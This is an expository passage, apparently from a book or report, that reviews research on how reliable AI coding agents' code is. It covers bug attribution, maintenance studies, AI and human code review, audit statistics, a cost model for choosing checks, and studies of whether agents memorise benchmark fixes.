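Another method, the SZZ algorithm (named after its inventors' initials), works backward from a bug fix to find who had last edited the lines that the fix changed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* used this method and found no sign that agents' pull requests carry a higher risk of bugs than human ones.

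SZZ would work well on the delivery fee error. When a developer corrects the ">", the algorithm traces the error to the agent's change, unless someone has since reformatted the line, in which case it may identify the reformatting instead. It would fail on the refund error because the developer fixes the refund code, which the algorithm traces to the change that added it years ago. SZZ is therefore most likely to misattribute errors in which a change breaks code elsewhere.

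SZZ, which matches bugs with the changes that introduced them, is quite noisy. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) used it and kept the best-ranked matches in each project, 1,168 pairs in all. A language model then checked these pairs and accepted only 736.

Reverts and SZZ also both miss errors that nobody has found. If people look less closely at agents' code, or use it less, it will appear to have fewer errors. The favourable results are therefore evidence against the claim that agents cause a lot of visible breakage, but they provide little evidence about quiet errors like the shop's.

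### Code that becomes costly to alter

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which found that Cursor adopters' surge in output faded after two months, also measured the quality of their code. It compared how each of the 806 projects changed after adopting Cursor with how similar projects that never adopted it changed over the same months. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and unlike the extra output, these increases lasted. The complexity score rises with features such as nested conditions and loops, which make code harder for a person to follow.

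Much of the increase in warnings and complexity came from there being more code. When He and colleagues accounted for the growth of the codebase in a second analysis, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. The larger figures still matter to a team that has to maintain the whole codebase, but only the 9% suggests that the code was more complex than code written by people.

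Projects with rising warnings and complexity also added less code afterwards, as one would expect if the code had become harder to work with. But the researchers estimate that complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel the gain from Cursor. They suspect that many developers lost patience with the tool and stopped using it.

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) repeated the comparison for projects that had accepted pull requests from a wider range of agents. They separated projects that already used an AI code editor from those with no earlier trace of one.

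| Projects | Commits | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent was the first visible AI tool (401) | +36% | +18% | +35% |
| Already used an AI editor (117) | +3% | +19% | +43% |

In the second group, chance could explain the increases in commits and warnings but not the increase in code complexity. These projects seem to have ended up with more complex code without getting more done. However, two months before adopting their first agent, they already had more complex code than the comparison projects, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase.

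Warnings and complexity scores are only predictions of later maintenance work. The controlled experiment mentioned earlier, in which other developers extended code written with AI, did not find the code harder to work with. Studies of agents' code in real projects are also fairly reassuring. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same projects. The agents' files had 1,543 later commits and the people's had 1,695, or about 3.0 and 3.3 per file.

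*Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from the day they were merged. At any given time, a line that had not yet been modified was about 17% less likely to be modified next if an agent wrote it than if a human did (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93, with each pull request weighted equally).

But code that survives a long time isn't necessarily correct. Developers leave code alone when it works, but also when nobody uses it or they are afraid to change it. The shop's faulty line will stay in place until someone notices the fault.

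*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* shows that the same code from Devin can appear to last longer than human code or to need changing sooner, depending on the weighting, the time window and the comparison. Results also vary widely between projects. In one, people had modified 17.2% of the lines that agents wrote under supervision and 93.2% of the lines that humans wrote, while in another the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%.

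Dividing by the size of the change can also mislead. Kraishan found that Claude Code's changes had far fewer later edits per changed line than people's changes, with medians of 0.5 and 5.3. But the difference in the raw number of later commits was negligible, so the gap probably reflects the size of Claude Code's pull requests more than their quality.

People made almost nine in ten of the later commits that modified agents' code, according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. A team that counts only the hours saved in writing the code leaves out the hours people spend maintaining it.

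### One outage, and what it can show

*Our First Outage from LLM-Written Code* (2025) describes an error that got through at Sketch, a company that made a coding agent. While reorganising the company's code, a language model moved a block from one file to another and changed one word in it, `break`, to `continue`. In a loop, `break` means stop and `continue` means go on to the next round. The word was in the loop's error handling, so when an error occurred, the program kept looping instead of stopping. Sketch deployed the change, and outages followed.

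The error was hard to see for two reasons. It had no effect until something else went wrong, and it was in code that was supposed to have been moved unchanged. A diff shows moved code as a deletion in one file and an addition in another, so a reader has to compare the two blocks word by word to find the difference. A person would normally have cut and pasted the block, which can't introduce this mistake.

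One case shows that an error can get through and how it happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar moves went well. Published cases are also a skewed sample, because an outage is hard to miss, while a company that overcharges a few customers by £4 may never notice.

Surveys are weak evidence of how many errors get through. Companies that sell testing or monitoring tools publish many of them, and these companies gain from a high number. Alarming shares of respondents report failures in production from AI-written code, but respondents often don't know which code an agent wrote, and they can report only the errors that someone found. A company where one change in 10,000 failed also gives the same "yes" as one where half did.

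### Estimating the rate by audit

A team can measure its own rate of missed errors without waiting for complaints. It takes a random sample of the changes it accepted over a period, including those that seem to be working, and gives it to people who neither requested nor approved those changes. These auditors compare each change with the original request and try to make it fail. They count an error only if they can reproduce it, which keeps false alarms out of the total.

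Suppose the auditors examine 60 accepted changes and find 3 that are wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. If the team accepts 1,000 changes a year, that range means about 10 to 140 escaped errors.

Auditors miss errors too, so the estimate needs a correction:

Escaped-error rate = share of changes found wrong / share of errors that the audit catches

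If the audit catches 70% of errors, the rate is 5%/0.7, or about 7%, and the interval becomes roughly 1.5% to 20%. That range is too wide for some decisions. In the earlier example, accepting ordinary features unchecked was the best choice only if fewer than about 6% were wrong. If the 60 changes were ordinary features that the team had accepted unchecked, the audit would not settle whether the team should continue to do so.

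The team can estimate the 70% catch rate by mixing changes with known errors into the audit without telling the auditors which they are. If the auditors catch 14 of 20, the best estimate is 70%, with an interval of about 46% to 88%. That uncertainty alone means the corrected rate could be between 6% and 11%. The planted errors should resemble ones that have escaped before, since obvious mistakes would make the audit look better than it is.

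Two people can audit the same changes separately to estimate the total number of errors, including those they both missed. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the first person caught 8 of the 10 that the second found, or 80%. Dividing the first person's 12 by 0.8 gives an estimated total of 15 errors, of which the two together found 14. This assumes that the errors one person misses are no harder for the other to find. In practice, both tend to miss the same difficult ones, so the true total is probably higher.

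An audit that finds no errors in 60 changes is still consistent with an error rate of about 5%, by the earlier rule of dividing three by the number of changes audited. If the auditors catch only 70% of errors, the rate could be about 7%.

A team may want to audit more of its riskier code, where the loss L from each error is larger. It then has to weight the results by each group's share of all changes. Suppose one change in ten affects payments, and the team audits 30 of those and 30 others. It finds 3 errors in the payment changes and none in the rest. Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 5%, which is too high because payment changes are half the sample but only a tenth of all changes. The correct estimate for all changes is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0%, or 1%. The 10% rate for payments is more useful, because the team can act on it separately.

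Comparing agents with people takes much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, a team would need to audit about 435 changes by agents and 435 by people. Few teams can audit that many for every new model, but an audit of 60 is enough to reveal a very bad rate. If a fifth of the accepted changes were wrong and the auditors caught 70% of the wrong ones, they would find about eight.

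## Choosing how to check, and how much

An audit counts errors that a team has already accepted. To catch more errors before accepting them, the team has to decide which checks to run on each kind of change. A check is worth making when (1 − p)dL exceeds c, so the team needs to know the share of wrong changes the check catches (d) and the time it takes (c), including the time people spend on false alarms.

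Linters and the project's existing tests come first because they take almost no human time, leaving the less obvious errors for later checks.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is an agent that reads a change and comments on possible faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested ten models in this role on 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people later fixed. Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the merge, and the rest were discovered afterwards. The researchers did not tell the models that there was a bug, and counted the bug as caught if one of a model's top five comments identified it.

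| Model | Caught, of bugs people found before the merge | Caught, of bugs people found after the merge | Average cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | $0.13 |

Opus 5 caught 71.9% of all the bugs, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Asking a model for a more comprehensive list of faults raised the catch rate by up to 5.8 percentage points and cost about 10% more, though it barely helped Opus 5. Pooling several agents' reviews raised the catch rate by up to 4.7 points at more than five times the cost.

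The models did up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from a large company's private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. A reviewer has to know the rest of the project or run the code to spot the others. Bugs were also harder to spot in larger changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file.

Reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Running code accounted for 8% of their steps. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described the intended behaviour. The shop's reviewer could make the same mistake if the agent wrote "orders of £50 or more ship free" in its summary.

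The study gives no false-alarm rate because the researchers judged only whether any comment on a change matched the known bug. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per change. If a developer needs two minutes to assess each one, a $3 review also takes about 12 minutes of the developer's time.

For evidence on false alarms, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, looked at what developers on GitHub did after an AI tool had reviewed their changes. They used two measures:

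Precision = suggestions the developer acted on / all the tool's suggestions

Recall = issues the developer addressed that the tool had raised / all issues the developer addressed

Between 21 March and 20 April 2026, Cubic had the highest precision of 15 code review tools, at 75.5%, with a recall of 46.6%. CodeRabbit had the highest recall, at 49.9%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was nearly 28 points lower for changes of 1,000 lines or more than for changes of up to 50 lines, almost entirely because recall was lower.

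Both measures only approximate the quantities in the cost model. Developers sometimes ignore a correct comment, which lowers precision, and an error that nobody noticed doesn't count against recall. Experts who read 150 of the comments judged that 60.7% identified real issues. A false comment also rarely leads a team to discard a good change. It mostly adds to c, because someone has to read it and decide it is wrong.

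Two of the paper's authors work for companies whose tools it ranks, but companies' own figures are even harder to compare. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites a benchmark in which the tool Greptile caught 82% of bugs and CodeRabbit caught 44%. Zhang and colleagues rank CodeRabbit first by recall and Greptile outside the top five. Osmani also reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings from its AI reviewer as incorrect. That could be true even if they ignored many of the findings as trivial.

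A tool can write useful comments and still miss most errors. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 past changes that each introduced a bug later recorded in SWE-bench Verified. AI judges rated 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the bugs. The best systems, running on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third. In the larger study, GPT-5 mini also caught about a third of the bugs found after merging, so better models probably explain much of the gap between this result and Opus 5's 64.2%.

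Agents can also review their own patches, but they may then repeat their first misreading of the request. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, tried to avoid this by hiding the request. Their method has four steps:

1. The model reads the issue and the record of the agent's work, without the patch, and reconstructs the reasoning behind the repair.
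2. It reads the patch and the code the agent had looked at, without the issue, and describes the problem that the patch seems to solve.
3. It compares that description with the real issue and checks whether the patch carries out the reasoning from the first step.
4. If either comparison shows a mismatch, the agent gets a plan for revising the patch.

For the shop's change, the second step might produce "orders above £50 should ship free", which doesn't match the request for "£50 or more".

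With this method, GPT-5 mini's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 56.2% to 63.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's rose from 75.8% to 79.4%. Ordinary self-review, in which the model compared the patch directly with the issue, lowered the two rates by 1.4 and 1.8 points. But in a different agent program, ordinary self-review raised GPT-5 mini's pass rate on 120 tasks from 37.5% to 53.3%. The new method raised it to 56.7%, so most of the gain there came from adding any review.

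The same model writes and reviews the patch, so the check is independent only in that it hides information. Li and colleagues ran each version once and didn't report how many wrong patches the method caught or how many correct ones it sent back. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a simpler rule with the same purpose, under which the agent must work out the expected result from the issue before looking at what its patch produces.

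### Human reviewers

Having a person review the change costs more, but that person may know things that are not in the code, such as what the customer wanted. People also seem to notice different problems than agents do. In the study of ten models, human reviewers were relatively better at catching code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were relatively better at catching severe bugs. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested AI tools on issues that human reviewers had raised and found that the tools raised only about 40% of them.

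Experiments on how people review AI-written code have mostly measured attention and opinion instead of errors caught. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People wrote all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at a passage for up to 60% longer when it had the label, but they didn't read it any more closely, judging by how far their eyes jumped between points. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many of them the participants found.

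*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier laboratory study in which 28 developers were poor at recognising machine-generated code. When the researchers told them that a machine had written the code, they checked more and repaired it better. Labelling machine-generated code is therefore an easy way to improve review, but the label may lose its effect in a codebase where nearly every change carries one.

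In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers, who use AI routinely, each review four pieces of code. A note saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings, but they rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when its author was labeled a principal engineer instead of a junior one. An agent's change submitted from a senior developer's account may benefit from the same bias.

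Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, yet some engineers left no comments on them. Partway through the study, the researchers began requiring at least one comment per review, which an engineer could still provide without finding the bug.

Giving people an AI review to start from doesn't necessarily help them find serious errors. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers did 72 reviews of code with planted problems. Those who started from a ChatGPT review found more low-severity problems, but the researchers saw no significant difference for the more serious ones. Current AI reviewers are much stronger than the one in the study, but the result is still a reason not to add a tool's catch rate to a person's, because people may spend their time on what the tool pointed out.

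None of these experiments gives a catch rate that a team could put into the cost model. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. In METR's blinded review, maintainers rejected 32% of human fixes that their projects had already merged, though often for faults that would have been quick to repair.

Reviewers can catch errors only in the changes they open. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that submit in bulk. If people review 30% of changes and catch 60% of the errors in them, they catch only 18% of all errors.

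Reviewers also need to understand the code, and relying on an assistant may weaken that understanding. In Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it. The assistant group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, a skill reviewers need to find faults in unfamiliar code. The assistant group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistant answered questions in a chat window and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study doesn't measure how years of supervising agents affect a reviewer.

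### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose two checks each catch 60% of wrong changes. If their misses are independent, the second check catches 60% of the 40% that got past the first, and 16% get through both. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second check catches nothing new and 40% still get through. Most pairs probably fall between these two cases.

A team should therefore judge a second check by how well it catches errors that the first one missed. The results for Opus 5 show roughly how well an AI reviewer does this after a person. The model caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so bugs that are hard for people seem to be somewhat harder for the model too.

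If a person catches 60 of 100 wrong changes, Opus 5 would then catch about 26 of the other 40, leaving 14. About 11 would be left if Opus 5 had the same overall catch rate but did equally well on bugs that people catch and bugs they miss. Its tendency to miss the same bugs as people therefore lets through about three more errors, but the second check still catches most of those the person missed.

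The researchers' combined catch rate of 82.1% for people and Opus 5 follows largely from how they chose the bugs, rather than from measuring the two working together. They chose a set of bugs of which people had already caught half, and Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the rest.

Using several AI reviewers is cheaper than adding a person, but the evidence that they catch bugs the others miss is mixed. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of these were flagged by only one tool. Osmani takes this as proof that different tools find different bugs, but four tools that raised many false alarms in random places would also rarely agree, so the figure is weak evidence without a count of how many flags were right.

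Zhang and colleagues' evidence is better because it uses known issues. They ran three versions of one experimental reviewer, each with a different combination of models, on 50 changes containing 136 issues. Each version found 48 issues, but the number found differed between versions on 34 of the 50 changes, so the versions must have missed partly different issues. Six of the issues were missed by all 20 tools the researchers tracked.

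Different models can still miss the same error if none of them has the information needed to recognise it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several small functions. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a loop that stopped one step too soon, in every run. For errors that only someone who knew the business rules would recognise, detection rates across a panel of four models from three families ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. One function calculated interest rates by the wrong method, and one model called the calculation correct in all five of its reviews while raising a different concern.

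These experiments used only a few short functions, but they show why adding reviewers may not help. If the issue misstates the shop's policy, any number of models can compare the code with the issue and agree that the code is right. Giving one reviewer the written policy would help more than adding three who haven't seen it.

Teams can't easily measure how often two models miss the same errors in real projects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) collected cases in which one AI system reviewed another's work, but the data didn't identify the underlying models or the true defects. A team can instead plant errors, run both checks on all of them and count those that both miss.

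### Comparison, generated inputs and proof

Reviewers read a program and infer what it does. Stronger checks run the program on many inputs or analyse it mathematically, and they need an oracle, which is a way to tell whether each result is correct.

An older version of the program can serve as an oracle. The shop's old code charged £4 on every order, and the requested change should affect only orders of £50 or more. A script can run both versions on every total from £0 to £100, in pence, and list the totals where the fee has changed. The list should contain 5,001 totals, starting at £50.00, but the agent's version produces 5,000, starting at £50.01.

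Comparing how two versions of a program behave works best when the behaviour shouldn't change, as when a developer reorganises code or translates it into another language. The comparison can't find errors that both versions share, and people often can't tell whether a difference is an error, as with most of the PatchDiff cases that researchers examined by hand.

If there is no older version, a team can write a rule that every result must satisfy and have a program check it on generated inputs. For the shop, one rule might be that a larger order never has a higher delivery charge. The agent's faulty function satisfies that rule for every possible total, so testing a million generated inputs would not reveal the error. A stricter rule, that delivery is free exactly when the total is at least £50, would reveal it, but only if the program tries £50. A thousand totals picked at random between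 £0 and £10,000 have about a 0.1% chance of including £50.

Good generators therefore deliberately try boundary values and unusual cases. Tao and colleagues give an example from Django in which an agent's first patch checked a value's type only if the value wasn't empty, so it didn't check an empty list. A separate agent had written a test for an empty list, which exposed the fault and led to a correct patch.

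To check code by formal proof, someone writes a specification in a mathematical language, and the agent writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A small checking program then accepts or rejects the proof. If the checker is sound, it never accepts code that violates the specification, but it does raise a false alarm, rejecting correct code, when the agent can't find a proof.

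*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs that provably met 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny leaves much of the proving to automatic tools, while Lean usually needs a more detailed proof. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year, so the 2025 figures probably understate what current models can do.

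Every task in that benchmark started with a finished specification, but in ordinary work somebody has to write one. If the shop's specification wrongly says that delivery is free exactly when the total is more than £50, an agent can prove that the faulty function meets it. The proof also covers only what the specification mentions, so it would not reveal that the refund code still adds £4 to every refund. With a proof, people review the specification instead of the program, which saves time only if the specification is shorter or easier to understand.

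An existing oracle becomes more valuable as the amount of code grows. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one person would need more than 33 forty-hour weeks to read it all. Bun's existing test suite made it possible to check the port against established behaviour without first reading every line.

A port is unusually easy to check, because the original program shows most of what the new one should do. But translation can introduce kinds of fault that the original never had, and the original's tests may not cover them. As with the agent-written `make`, the team should also run the new version alongside the old one on real work before switching users over.

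### Accepting code that nobody has read

The main argument for leaving some code unread is that reading takes time that could prevent more harm elsewhere. Reading a low-risk change can make the team less safe if it takes time that someone needed to read a payment change. Bhati adds that a rule requiring people to read every line limits an agent's output to what they can read.

Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who merges about 40 pull requests a day on his own projects and has largely stopped reviewing the code. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start, runs automated checks on the results and steps in when an agent gets stuck. He still verifies the output, but most of his own effort now comes before the code is written. This is one person's account with no measured error rate, and Osmani points out that Chen has neither a large team nor a decade-old system to protect.

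The first objection is that a team that never reads its code has little evidence that p is high, because it isn't looking for the errors it would need to count. Automated checks may all miss the same error, especially if related models wrote the code, the tests and the review. No check compares the code with a requirement that nobody wrote down.

Unread code can also make later errors worse. When a change fails, somebody who has never seen the code has to work out what it does while the fault is affecting users. This raises L in the cost model for every unread change. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that leaving code unread may also make people less able to repair it.

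*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* concludes that the evidence supports fully automated review only for narrow changes with minor consequences. That seems right for 2026, but the boundary depends on catch rates that rose by half in five months, so a team should expect to move it. Unwritten requirements will limit automated review for longer, because even a better model can't check code against a policy it has never been given.

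### A policy for three kinds of change

The cost model turns these arguments into a policy. Suppose a team's agent produces changes that are 90% likely to be correct once they pass the existing tests. The team can add three checks, in order of cost:

- An AI review takes a developer 8 minutes, mostly to deal with false alarms, and catches 60% of wrong changes.
- A person reading the change takes 25 minutes and catches half of the errors that the AI review missed.
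- Independent tests, written from the original request by someone who hasn't seen the code, take 40 minutes and catch 60% of the errors still left.

These numbers are invented. The gain from adding each check is:

Gain = share of changes still wrong × share of those the check catches × L − c

For an internal tool with an L of 600 minutes, the AI review gains 0.10 × 0.6 × 600 − 8, or 28 minutes per change, and leaves 4% of changes wrong. Having a person then read every change would prevent an average loss of 0.04 × 0.5 × 600, or 12 minutes, but take 25 minutes. For payment code with an L of 6,000 minutes, the same reading prevents an average loss of 120 minutes and is clearly worthwhile. The independent tests then prevent another 72 minutes of loss for 40 minutes' work.

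| Kind of change | V, in minutes | L, in minutes | Checks after the existing tests | Value without those checks | Value with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 60 | 30 | None | 51 | 51 |
| Internal tool | 120 | 600 | AI review | 48 | 76 |
| Payment code | 240 | 6,000 | AI review, a human reader and independent tests | −384 | 95 |

The team merges prototype changes unread. For most internal-tool changes, it reads only the lines that the AI reviewer comments on. Someone who knows the payment system reads every payment change, and the independent tests cover boundary values and compare old and new results. If a payment change is too large to read carefully, the team sends it back to the agent to split up.

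The team should categorize code by what it touches, regardless of who or what wrote it. A one-line edit to the shop's delivery fee changes what customers pay, so it counts as payment code even though it looks trivial. Osmani warns that the danger comes when a prototype gains users but its developers keep their old habits. The team should therefore reclassify a prototype before anyone depends on it.

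Changing either of two assumptions could change what the team should check. If the human reader catches only 10% of what the AI reviewer missed, instead of half, reading a payment change takes 25 minutes and prevents a loss of 24 minutes on average, so the team would do better to spend that time on a different kind of check. If an error in the internal tool would waste more than 1,250 minutes, a person should read those changes too. An error could take that long to fix if, for example, nobody understands the unread code well enough to repair it quickly.

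## Whether useful output shows reasoning

To choose its checks, a team needs p, the chance that a change is correct, and it estimates p from the agent's past results. That works only if the agent does about as well on future changes. Some critics doubt that it will, because an agent can produce working code without having worked out why it works. Their argument has four steps:

1. Measures of usefulness count outcomes, such as tests passed, changes merged and hours saved.
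2. An agent can reach the same outcome by recalling a published fix, by trying edits until the tests pass, or by reasoning about the code.
3. The measures therefore can't show which of these happened.
4. The difference matters when nobody checks the code, because an agent that succeeds by recall or by trial and error may fail on a case that is unfamiliar or that no test covers.

The first three steps are hard to dispute for a single result. If the shop's agent had correctly written ">=", nobody could tell from the code whether it had worked out the boundary from the request or reproduced a common pattern. Results on many varied tasks can be more informative, because recall and reasoning should fail on different tasks. The fourth step is a claim about how agents behave, so it needs evidence.

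### Two older arguments

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type in a conversation of limited length. The machine could converse as well as a person just by looking up each reply. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced, not only on what the behaviour is.

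The shop could have a similar machine, a table that lists the right delivery fee for every order up to £10,000. Nobody placing orders in that range could distinguish it from a calculation. The difference would appear on an order of £10,001, or when the shop raised its threshold. Most software has too many possible inputs for such a table, and Block's machine would also be far too large to build. Success on a wide range of inputs that nobody could have listed in advance is therefore evidence against pure lookup.

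In "Programming as Theory Building" (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called a theory. People who have this understanding can explain how the program relates to the world, justify its design and see how to fit in a new requirement. In one of his cases, a team that took over another team's compiler had full documentation but still proposed additions that would have spoiled the design. The original team saw the problem at once.

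*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) applies Naur's argument to coding agents. The model doesn't learn from the work it does, so the programmer has to build the theory and carry it from one task to the next. *Are Coding Agents Great Programmers?* (2026), a blog post by someone who uses agents every day, describes the consequences. Agents fix the immediate problem and pass the tests, but they tend to add conditions and near-copies of existing code where a good engineer would rethink the design. The post attributes this to the models' limited working memory and their training to predict the next piece of text. Its evidence is one person's experience, without measurements, and how a model was trained doesn't by itself show what it can do.

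### A definition that can be tested

For a team deciding whether to trust unchecked code, a workable definition is that an agent reasons about code to the extent that its results depend on the code's behavior and the request, rather than on whether the material looks familiar.

This gives two predictions. The agent should do about as well as before after a change that affects only the code's appearance, such as renaming a function. If the code's behaviour or the request changes, the agent's answer should change to match. For example, if the request says delivery is free on orders of "more than £50" instead of "£50 or more", the shop's agent should write ">" instead of ">=".

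The two predictions concern how far the agent's success extends, which is what the team needs to know, though Block could object that this is still a test of behaviour. The definition also allows for degrees of reasoning. People read badly named code more slowly and make more mistakes in it, so a small drop in the agent's success after renaming doesn't show that it isn't reasoning.

### How much agents remember

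SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, so models may have been trained on both the issues and their fixes. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models an issue and the name of its project, without any of the code, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects, the highest score was 53% according to the paper's text and 56% according to its chart.

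Some issues mention the file, but the gap remained when the researchers left those out. On the remaining tasks, o3 scored 70% on Verified and 47% on the outside projects. Some of the outside projects are large, such as PyTorch, so the right file may be harder to guess. A comparison within the same projects is fairer. On mostly newer issues from SWE-bench's own projects, o3 scored 59%, also well below 76%.

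An experienced Django developer would also know where things are in Django, and that knowledge is useful. A second test gives more direct evidence of memorised fixes. Models saw only the code just before the place the developer fixed, and they reproduced at least one edited passage word for word in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks, with Claude 4 Opus the highest. Some of those passages may be short and predictable.

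A model that could recall a fix might still solve the task without recalling it. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the code and ran the agents again to find out how much familiarity contributes. They reworded the issues, renamed the project's files, functions and variables, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the fault without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The faults and the official tests stayed the same.

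| Model | Tasks passed, original code | Tasks passed, disguised code | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |

Gemini's drop may be the largest partly because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Renaming caused most of the drop in the three models for which they tested each change separately, while rewording the issue made little or no difference. Agents also took many more steps on disguised code. In the two models analysed in detail, more than 80% of the extra steps went into finding and reading code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

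Names also carry meaning, so replacing them may make code harder to understand even for an agent that has never seen it. Chen and colleagues checked this on 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4 mini. The model passed 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. That supports memory as the explanation for the lower pass rate on disguised SWE-bench Verified tasks, but a proportional drop here would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

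The models kept between 75% and 92% of their original pass rates when the projects were disguised, so familiar names and layout can't account for most of their success. A model may still sometimes recognise a disguised project.

Word-for-word copying looks even less important in newer systems. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared passing solutions by leading agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, with the developers' patches, and found little overlap on refactoring tasks. An agent could still remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently, and SWE-Bench Pro V2 doesn't rule this out either. Dan and colleagues note that its fixes were public before the models they tested existed, and cutting off internet access during the test doesn't affect what a model learned in training.

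### Orderly work and lucky passes

Another approach is to look at the steps an agent took. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,815 runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using one agent program with eight models. 1,136 of the runs passed the tests.

Their method labels each step as exploring, editing, checking or organising the work. It then merges several passing runs on the same task into a branching map of routes that have worked, and scores each run against a map built without it. The quality score, from 0 to 100, is:

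Quality = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages + 0.12 × sequence + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Each part also runs from 0 to 100:

- Coverage is the share of the closest known route that the run followed.
- Coherence is higher when the agent moves from exploring to editing to checking, and lower when it backtracks or retries blindly.
- Stages is the share of the known route's kinds of work that the run matched at least once.
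- Sequence measures how similar the order of those kinds of work was.
- Alignment measures whether the run took the map's individual steps in roughly the same order.
- Outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

A passing run counts as a lucky pass if its quality score is below 47. For example, a passing run that scores 20 for coverage, 50 for coherence, 67 for stages, 40 for sequence and 20 for alignment has a quality score of about 46.4, so it is a lucky pass. If its coverage were 25, its quality score would be about 47.6 and it would not count as lucky.

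Across all models, 10.7% of passes were lucky, but the rate varied greatly.

| Model | Runs that passed | Passes that were lucky |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% |

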